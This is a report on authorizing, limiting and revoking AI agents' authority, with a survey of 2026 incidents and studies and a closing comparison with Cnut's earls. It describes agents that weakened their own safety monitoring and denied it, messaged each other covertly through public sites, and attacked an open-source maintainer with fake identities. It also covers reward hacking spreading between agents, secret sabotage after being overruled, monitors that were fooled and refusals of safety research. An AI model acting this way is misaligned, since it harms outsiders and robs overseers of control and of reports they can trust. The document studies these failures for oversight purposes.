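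Many developers use long-lived keys instead because they are quick to set up. According to NIST's post, people often leave these keys in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds them can use them. One remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a secret key that its user must also hold, so a thief can't use the token without the key.

A short expiry limits the damage when a supplier's system does not check whether a token has been revoked. Suppose each of the forty agents could place an order every ten seconds. If their tokens still worked for fifteen minutes after the firm revoked them, the agents could place 3,600 more orders. If the tokens worked for only one more minute, the agents could place 240.

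An expiry date is only a rough substitute for ending an agent's authority when its purpose ends. If the laboratory cancels a project on Tuesday but the project's token lasts until Friday, the agent can keep buying for it until then. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution". Every check succeeds because no system has a record that the project is over.

The right scope is also hard to choose in advance. In their review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that users normally give an agent a goal and let it choose the steps. The laboratory's agent could order a part from a catalogue or upload a confidential drawing to get a quote for a custom one. Both routes lead to a purchase, but the second also requires permission to send the drawing outside the firm.

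### Checking and recording each action

A system that checks a token only at the start of a session can miss later changes, such as the head of the laboratory leaving the firm or the budget running out. Bucci and colleagues argue that the system should check authority again each time the agent acts, and refuse by default if the check fails or can't be completed. They allow exceptions for emergencies, where refusing could do more harm than continuing, but want designers to justify them explicitly.

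Each check should also cover only one kind of access, so permission to read a document does not include permission to pass it on. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant that prepares a report from approved records needs separate permissions to read the records, send them to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewing agent, and deliver the report.

A person could approve every action instead, but people soon stop reading the requests. NIST's post compares this to an attack in which hackers send login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "allow". The firm therefore has to decide which purchases a person should review.

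*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that allocate tasks, transfer authority and responsibility, set clear roles and boundaries, and establish trust. It lists eleven features of a task that should affect how it is delegated. Two of the most useful here are reversibility and verifiability. The agent can draft an order freely because a draft is easy to discard, but it should face stricter limits before it sends money or an email to a supplier. The firm can easily check whether a box of gloves arrived, but not whether a five-year contract was the best one available.

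Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise. With three sub-agents in each department, the manufacturer has 160 agents. The researchers do not say how many agents one person can oversee, because this depends on the task and on how much error the firm will tolerate.

The firm also needs a log that connects each action to the grant that allowed it. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed the permission and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid permission, and the designers fixed the problem with a single signature over both. In the laboratory, a useful log entry would include the order, the sub-agent, the agent that hired it, the original grant and the result of the check, rather than only "order placed".

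### Why a sub-agent's authority should only shrink

When an agent gives authority to a sub-agent, it creates a delegation chain. The basic rule is attenuation, which means each agent can pass on all or part of its authority but never more than it has. The laboratory's agent, which can order goods worth up to £10,000, might let its ordering sub-agent spend up to £2,000 at one supplier and let its quoting sub-agent read catalogues but buy nothing.

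If every agent in the chain follows the rule, no agent at the end can have more authority than the firm first granted. The firm can then set a limit without knowing how many sub-agents there will be or who built them. A single agent that breaks the rule removes this protection. For example, if a quoting agent has permission to place orders, instructions hidden in a supplier's web page could trick it into placing one.

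The rule does not limit what sub-agents can spend in total. The laboratory's agent could give each of its three sub-agents a monthly budget of £50,000, no more than its own, and together they could spend £150,000. The firm therefore also needs a shared count of spending. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposed system, Bounded Agents, that tracks budgets and past actions across a session.

A sub-agent can also stay within its limits but miss the purpose of the task. Tomašev and colleagues call the instructions that an agent carries out without question its "zone of indifference". Suppose the laboratory wants gloves that resist a particular acid. Its agent tells the quoting agent to find chemical-resistant gloves, and the quoting agent passes on a request for the cheapest ones. Every request is permitted, but the gloves don't resist the acid. The researchers want agents to question ambiguous instructions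 or refer them to a person, which requires more of an agent than staying within the limits of its credential.

Current tokens are awkward to use for long chains of agents. In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain that an OAuth token's contents are fixed when it is issued, and that a chain may need several tokens nested inside one another. They propose storing each delegation as a relationship that the system looks up when the agent makes a request. The relationship can have conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or allowing the agent to edit proposals but not budgets. They prove that their method works with existing access rules and measure how much it slows access checks on large synthetic models.

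Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues that forbidding delegation altogether makes systems less safe. Suppose someone has permission to read and change a database and wants to run a program they don't fully trust. If they can't give the program read-only permission, they may give it their own credential, which also lets it make changes. The log will then record the program's actions under their name. Karp would instead ask people not to delegate, and record their reasons if they do it anyway. This relies on people to give honest reasons, so it suits getting price quotes better than making payments.

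### Authority that an agent can earn

The firm may want to start a new agent with small orders and trust it with larger ones later. But an agent can change after the firm has tested it, by storing new instructions in its memory, for example, or by adding a tool. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose rules for both situations. A grant in their model has three parts:

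- **A ceiling.** This is everything the agent could ever be allowed to do under the grant. Only the user can replace it, by issuing a new grant.
- **Active authority.** This is what the agent may do now. The system can reduce it at any time but can increase it only when specified evidence supports the change.
- **A transition envelope.** This is the list of changes to the agent or its task that the grant can survive.

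The laboratory could set a ceiling of £10,000 an order and start the agent at £1,000. After three good months, it might raise the limit to £5,000. If the agent then requested a £20,000 limit and permission to change bank details, it could get at most the overlap between the request and the ceiling, which is £10,000 an order but not permission to change bank details.

The envelope works separately from the spending limit. The laboratory might let the agent remember new prices but not switch to a different model. If the provider replaced the model overnight, the system would suspend the grant before the next purchase, even if that purchase was only £20 worth of paper, because the agent would no longer be the one the laboratory had tested.

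Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling, however it changes, if certain conditions hold. A monitor that the agent can't alter must check every protected action, and delegated authority must also stay within a ceiling. The proof is a chain in which each item contains the one before it:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling.

The first step is the weakest in practice. If someone altered the ordering tool so that it also sent each order to a competitor, the tool would have an effect that was not in the request the monitor checked, and the proof would no longer apply. Even when it applies, the proof does not show that the laboratory wanted a particular purchase, only that the purchase was within the ceiling.

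If the agent writes its own delivery reports, it may be able to get from the £1,000 limit to the full £10,000 by writing favourable ones. The lower limit then offers no firm protection against a dishonest or hijacked agent. The laboratory would need evidence that the agent can't produce, such as a check by the warehouse staff.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (November 2026) proposes a similar design for financial trading. An agent's working authority can shrink, grow and recover as conditions change, but only the person the agent trades for can raise its upper limit.

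### What is left when the firm withdraws authority

At 2 p.m. the firm cancels the laboratory agent's task, revokes its token and sees its program stop. Zhu and Wang show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026) why these signs are not enough to confirm that the revocation succeeded.

Cancelling an agent's task is only a request to stop. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other, both let a task continue for a while after someone cancels it. Revoking an access token blocks that token, but the agent may have already used it to obtain others. When a program ends, work it has sent elsewhere may still be running.

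Zhu and Wang consider a revocation complete when three conditions hold. Every service that could act on the old grant has put up a barrier against it. Everything those services accepted before their barriers went up is accounted for. And no service can accept anything more that depends on the old grant. They propose this procedure:

1. The firm makes a permanent record that the grant has ended. From then on, nobody can issue new authority under it.
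2. Each service that can carry out an order puts up its barrier.
3. Each service lists the work it still has under the old grant. It then ends that work, records it as accepted before the barrier, or moves it to a separate grant that is sufficient by itself.
4. A coordinator matches every message sent between services with a record that the other side accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
5. An independent checker decides whether the revocation is complete, incomplete or impossible to determine.

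The procedure makes a large difference to what happens on Thursday afternoon:

| Left over at 2 p.m. | After the firm cancels the task and revokes the token | After the full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's website has cached its approval of the agent | The website may accept orders until it checks again | Its barrier rejects new orders |
| The ordering sub-agent has a token of its own | The token may still work | The barrier rejects it too |
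| An order is queued for midnight | The order may go through, because the queue has already accepted it | The order is removed, or rejected at the barrier |
| A supplier accepted an order at 1:59 | The order stands | The order stands, with a record that it came before the barrier |
| An order sent at 1:59 has had no reply | The firm does not know whether it exists, and a retry could duplicate it | The revocation is not complete until the supplier accounts for it |
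| The delivery sub-agent also works for the sales team under another grant | The firm may stop valid work, or leave the old authority in use | The sub-agent keeps only the work that the other grant covers |
| The quoting sub-agent has copied a price list | The copy remains | The copy remains |

Suppliers can still accept some orders after the firm ends the grant but before their barriers take effect. A supplier whose barrier takes effect at 2:02, for example, can accept an order that arrives at 2:01. Under Zhu and Wang's procedure, the revocation can still succeed as long as the supplier records exactly what it accepted and when.

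In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu consider this race between revocation and action unavoidable and recommend that organizations decide beforehand whether actions already under way may finish. Whether the manufacturer must pay for the order is a separate matter of contract and agency law.

The firm also has to choose how much to revoke. If it authorized the agents for all forty departments in one grant, it can stop them all at once but can't stop the laboratory's agent alone. If it made a separate grant for each department, it can stop any one agent, but it has to complete forty revocations on Thursday to stop them all.

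### How well has anyone tested this?

Zhu and Wang simulated seventeen cases, with no outside companies involved, and every outcome matched their predictions. In three runs without barriers, an action scheduled earlier still went through. The system had only cancelled the task in two of these runs, and had ended the grant in the third. It rejected the same kind of action in two runs with barriers, in one where it restarted partway through, and in one where an outdated process tried to act. A separate program then checked the records of all seventeen cases and caught all 44 false versions that the researchers gave it.

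The procedure worked as designed in a small, controlled setting, but that doesn't show it would work with hundreds of real suppliers. The firm needs a complete list of the services its agents can reach, and every service has to cooperate. If one supplier can't block an old grant or report what it has accepted, the checker can't declare the revocation complete, however long the firm waits.

For a manufacturer that sends some orders by email, this could be the usual result. A more practical design might send all orders through the firm's own gateway and put the barrier there. The barrier would stop orders that had not yet left the firm, but not those already in a supplier's inbox.

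Zhou and Zhang's review suggests a stricter test for systems like these, in which evaluators check both what an agent did and what it could still have done without permission. If the laboratory's agent placed no orders after 2 p.m., the revocation may have worked, or the laboratory may have needed nothing that afternoon.

### Requiring the model to accept shutdown

All these controls apply to credentials and to the services that check them. A developer could also write a rule for the model itself and train it to accept being shut down.

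If the purchasing agent followed such a rule, it would stop ordering when told to and would not look for another credential. This would help where the firm had forgotten to put up a barrier. But whether the agent follows the rule depends on how well training instils it, and agents have exceeded their authority before. A barrier at the supplier works even if the agent ignores the instruction. The rule also wouldn't cancel the order queued for midnight, which will run whether or not the agent has accepted shutdown.

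Operators already have some written guidance on stopping agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One is to shut down unwanted activity, and another is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. The practices may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

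### What is in use and what is proposed

The manufacturer could build much of this system today with existing standards. OAuth 2.0 can provide tokens with a scope and an expiry time, and SPIFFE can give each agent its own verifiable identity inside the firm. The hardest parts are limits that still apply at the end of a long chain of agents and revocation that also takes effect at other companies.

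| Part of the system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, SPIFFE and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Available now |
| Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent | Available now, with broad scopes and cancellation by request |
| Transaction Tokens, which carry the limits of a grant along a chain | Emerging standard |
| Ibrahim and Li's stored delegations | Research proposal with proofs and speed tests |
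| Zhang and Zhang's fixed ceiling | Research proposal with proofs |
| Zhu and Wang's revocation procedure | Research proposal with simulated tests |
| Tomašev and colleagues' framework | Conceptual proposal |

Companies have also begun to sell or release tools for managing AI agents' authority. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that controls what agents can do as they run, with optional hardware monitoring.

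Official standards for agents are less advanced. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last longer than a task, and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to an August NIST post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). An October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), discussed design principles. In November, NIST still described the demonstration of these controls as a planned project.

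In September NIST (2026) published final, more general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. A firm can apply this advice to an agent's token, but it still has to trace the work the agent has passed on. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, as saying in August that the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

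The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body that develops identity standards, is working on delegation more directly. It hosts the threat model by Bucci and colleagues and the report by Bucci and Lu. In June 2026 the first was an editor's draft and the second a "pre-draft" with no abstract yet, and the foundation had ratified neither. The threat model's main recommendation is a common set of rules, usable with existing protocols, for deciding whether a grant is still valid when an agent acts on it. It does not propose a new kind of token.

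## Do AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

AI agents do not always stay within the authority they are given. During 2026, agents from several developers attacked outside computer systems, posted messages on strangers' websites and weakened the software that monitored them. Most of the well-documented cases happened in security tests with some safeguards turned off, so they show what agents can do but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

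### Four kinds of overreach

An agent can exceed its authority for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a purchasing agent is allowed to buy a pump only from approved suppliers, and none of them has one in stock.

| Kind of overreach | What the agent might do | How a tester could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instruction | Take "get one today" as permission to use any supplier | State the limit more clearly and see whether the agent keeps to it |
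| Over-persistence | Buy elsewhere, despite knowing the limit, because nothing else has worked | Put a pump in stock at an approved supplier and see whether the overreach stops |
| Reward-seeking | Enter a false supplier code, because its training rewarded any order that passed an automatic check | Change what the check rewards and see whether the behaviour changes too |
| Deliberate disobedience | Buy elsewhere because it objects to the approved suppliers | Compare runs in which it has a reason to object with runs in which it has none |

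A clearer instruction would correct a misreading, but it would do little about an agent that had understood the first one.

### The incidents OpenAI published

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one case in June, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

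On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The denial fits poorly with a simple misreading, since an agent that thought it had permission had no obvious reason to hide what it did. But models also make false statements about their own actions by mistake, so the denial does not prove concealment.

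Other OpenAI agents used public websites to exchange messages. They made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports ten more sites and says that the agents' test instructions ruled out this kind of communication. A gap in the instructions therefore does not explain the agents' behavior.

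### The British test of Mythos 5

We know much more about a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, the institute left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations.

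| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

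AISI concluded that the agents had acted this way to finish the task. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. It had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend, needed such instructions.

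In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic examined the same runs and also counted nine of 43. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company judged its model's conduct severe.

### Was it a misunderstanding?

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

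After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly, saying that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section to its notes telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such an order in the opening instructions, which the agent might be more likely to follow than its own notes.

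Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and looked for them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to go ahead. An agent that was merely confused should have made some errors in the other direction. They suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they had no access to that training and call their evidence indirect.

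Anthropic reached a similar view of four other incidents, in which its models gained access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access but had mistakenly left it on. In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

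The three models Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic reran the incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model concluded that it was using a copy of the internet and stopped when it discovered its mistake, though in most reruns it carried on. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A clearer statement of scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but much less with Mythos 5.

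Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in its training, but found that adding more exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

### Why the incidents give no general rate

The 21% figure for Mythos 5 applies only to AISI's test, which had disabled filters and faulty instructions. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

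OpenAI's 19 cases do not give a rate, because the number of uneventful runs is unknown. OpenAI also selected which cases to publish. Engadget reported that the company chose not to publish the forum incident because it resembled cases it had already shared. According to Fortune (2026), no American law required OpenAI to publish it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two days.

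Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as bad as the four, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access. Most of the agents probably had no chance to attack an outside system, so four in 481 million is a poor estimate of how often agents do so when they can.

### How often do agents overstep in simulations?

Researchers can count every run in a simulation, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated security challenges in which an agent had already failed several times and could attack an unrelated third party instead. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

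| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

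GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored the same, but GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because an attack looked too difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier.

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret. These models often wrote that they might be in a test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. They may have become better behaved, or better at recognizing tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful with a real target, since in 89% of runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fake.

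Rates also vary with the scenario. In a simulation that Anthropic built, where the task could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Yet those two newer models almost never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulation. A firm choosing an agent should therefore give more weight to how a model behaves in conditions like the firm's own than to any single published rate.

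### Cheating that spreads between agents

A firm that tests one agent at a time may miss problems that appear only in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so no correct solution could pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

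When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had not seen anyone else cheat, 33% of team members broke the rule against cheating. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The rule against cheating stayed the same throughout.

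An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. When agents saw one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

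Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

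Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted, so cheating does not always spread. The experiments were a harsh test of the other models, because Vaid usually planted the first cheat and honest work could never pass. They are good evidence that cheating can spread, but not of how often it starts in a working firm.

### Teams in which nobody is responsible

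Agents in a team can also let a problem through without cheating, if each leaves it to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, compares teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks and finds that the teams acted less safely. They tested their work less, discovered fewer harms, and were less likely to fix the ones they discovered. Once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the gap between teams and single agents was no longer statistically significant.

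They then tried some remedies:

| Remedy | Gain in safety score | Gain left after controlling for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one agent as safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 |
| Giving the team a safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| Both | 0.318 | 0.120 |

About three quarters of the safety lead's effect disappears when we account for testing, discovery and fixing, so the lead seems to have worked mainly by getting the team to do these things. The document hardly affected testing, discovery or fixing, and the researchers infer that it instead made agents more cautious in their individual decisions. That would explain why the two remedies worked best together. This breakdown is statistical, and an experiment that forced some teams to test more would be stronger evidence.

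Agents can cause trouble for one another even if they all obey. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which people shared limited resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. An agent that competes hard for its user may be within its authority, so tightening each agent's permissions would not necessarily solve this.

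### Whom does the agent serve?

To detect reward-seeking, researchers have to separate what the grader wants from what everyone else wants. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose what the grader wanted more often. This is direct evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, though a released model, which has had safety training, may behave differently.

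In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate disobedience. In one of their simulations, a project lead at an AI company has overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. They ran this simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 runs and openly interfered in 8 more. In one of the secret cases, it first reasoned that open resistance would fail, and later admitted under direct questioning that it had put its own judgement above its instructions, so it had evidently not misunderstood them.

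Secret interference was otherwise rare. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did it once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was common, and each of the 11 models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked or changed the work without permission, and told the team, in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these figures do not estimate how often this happens in real laboratories. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed cases, although some of the models often refused the work.

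In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works for a company founder who is hiding a payment from investors. In one run, the model helped him mislead the investors and removed the payment from a file. In another, it warned them after he had told it to stop taking actions. A firm could reasonably worry both that the model was too obedient in the first run and that it disobeyed in the second.

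Researchers have done less to measure whether an agent stays loyal when someone other than its principal puts pressure on it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but came to involve other people. One danger it describes is that an assistant treats a bystander's words as its own user's instructions. An agent that does this has misidentified its principal, which is different from being disloyal. A test of loyalty would therefore have to make clear who the principal was, then have someone else press the agent to act against the principal's wishes.

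### Which causes can we tell apart?

Researchers can often separate misreading from the other causes by rerunning a case with clearer information. Anthropic distinguished Opus 4.7 from Mythos 5 this way. Researchers can also identify deliberate disobedience when an agent knows the instruction, objects to it and acts against it. Neither AISI nor Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 objected to its instructions, and it seems to have been trying to complete its task throughout.

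Over-persistence and reward-seeking are much harder to separate. If training rewarded a model for finishing tasks, both would produce an agent that keeps going when it should stop. Højmark and colleagues could tell the difference because they controlled what the model believed about its grader, but nobody controlled this in the real incidents. Vaid's results are similarly ambiguous. The agents may have copied an accepted cheat because they took acceptance as permission, or because they learned from it how to pass. The labels "accepted" and "rejected" made a large difference, which supports the first explanation, but many agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

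An agent's written reasoning is not enough to establish whether it stayed within its authority, because the reasoning may be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads this reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident the company studied. The model had argued that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted that argument too.

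Outsiders have even less information. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of such cases, notes that public accounts often contain too little detail to grade or interpret. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. To tell whether the two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring misread their limits or persisted too far, investigators would also need to rerun the cases with the limits spelled out.

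## Which lessons carry over from earls to AI agents?

The lessons from Cnut's rule that carry over best are about the ruler's own arrangements, such as who else reports to him, whether he can enforce a dismissal, and who takes over when he dies. Lessons that depend on what earls wanted or feared are the least applicable, because an AI agent may have no such wants or fears.

Writers have compared AI agents with Egyptian slave-soldiers, Chinese chancellors and the guardians of child kings, but none of these comparisons involves Cnut's earls. His reign suggests six lessons for people who delegate to AI agents, though these are inferences from history, not established findings about AI.

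### Why an AI agent is not an earl

Cnut could threaten an earl's land, relatives and life, but an AI agent's conduct comes mainly from its training and instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) asks whether the usual ways of controlling human agents would work on AI agents.

| Method | How Cnut used it | Why it may work less well on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Land, rank and marriage | The agent does not, by default, value money or status |
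| Monitoring | Assemblies, bishops and complaints | The agent may act too fast, or do work that is too hard to judge |
| Enforcement | Outlawry and killing | The agent has no property or freedom to lose, and stopping it may be costly |

A developer could try to supply the missing motive by training an agent to value money or its own freedom. Kolt warns that this could backfire. A purchasing agent that wanted money would have a reason to cheat the firm, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Economists argue that a governor will be honest only if his post is worth more to him than what he could gain by abusing it. That condition doesn't help with an agent that does not care about keeping its post.

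Kolt also argues that AI agents often do harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty, as when a customer-service agent gets a company's policy wrong. Rewards and punishments would not correct such mistakes. But incompetence does not explain every case. In simulations, Mythos 5 attacked an outsider even though it could say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person.

The law could punish the companies behind an agent instead, but it may be hard to tell which one was at fault. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that one company may train the model, another run it and a third build the agent, before a user gives it instructions. An outsider may also be unable to tell whether a company made a careless mistake or knowingly took a risk.

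Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose each of a manufacturer's forty purchasing agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, there is a 33% chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all of them do. If failures instead come from a shared flaw that affects all forty at once, the chance of any failure falls to 1%, but every agent fails when it happens.

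Cnut was closer to the first situation, because when he outlawed Thorkell he still had Eric, Godwine and others to govern for him. Real AI agents fall in between. Mythos 5 overstepped in some runs of the British test but not in most, so copies share tendencies without always acting alike.

Copying also has an advantage. Researchers can restart an agent from the same point with one thing changed, whereas Cnut could not return to 1019 to see how Thorkell would behave under closer watch. What researchers learn from one agent is likely to apply to its copies.

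An agent's speed makes its work harder to review, but not harder to record. If each of the forty agents placed an order every ten seconds, a person who needed a minute to review an order could check only one in 240. The firm could still log every order and search the log later, whereas Cnut had to rely on what people told him. But the log must contain the right facts, and Cheong and colleagues note that today's records are designed for finding software faults and may not show whose instructions led to an action.

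### Loyalty and outsiders in agency law

Agency law requires people who act on behalf of others to be loyal to them. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an AI agent that is told to buy an item for less than $500. It finds one for $425 but buys another for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The purchase is within budget, and the customer may never hear of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

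Like AI agents, Cnut's earls had divided loyalties, but he could see many of their competing ties, such as family and marriage. An AI agent's user may not know whom else it serves, because the company that deploys it can add instructions the user never sees. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also warn that an agent loyal only to its user might ignore the developer's safety rules.

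The law also protects outsiders who deal with an agent. If a company gives someone a vice-president's title, email signature and purchase orders, a supplier can usually rely on these signs, and the company may have to honour a contract it never authorized. Lawyers call this apparent authority. In Snorri's story about Ulf, the Danes relied on Cnut's seal in much the same way, although Emma had obtained it without his knowledge. A firm that limits an AI agent's authority should therefore tell its suppliers about the limit. Cnut's writs similarly announced an order to a whole shire.

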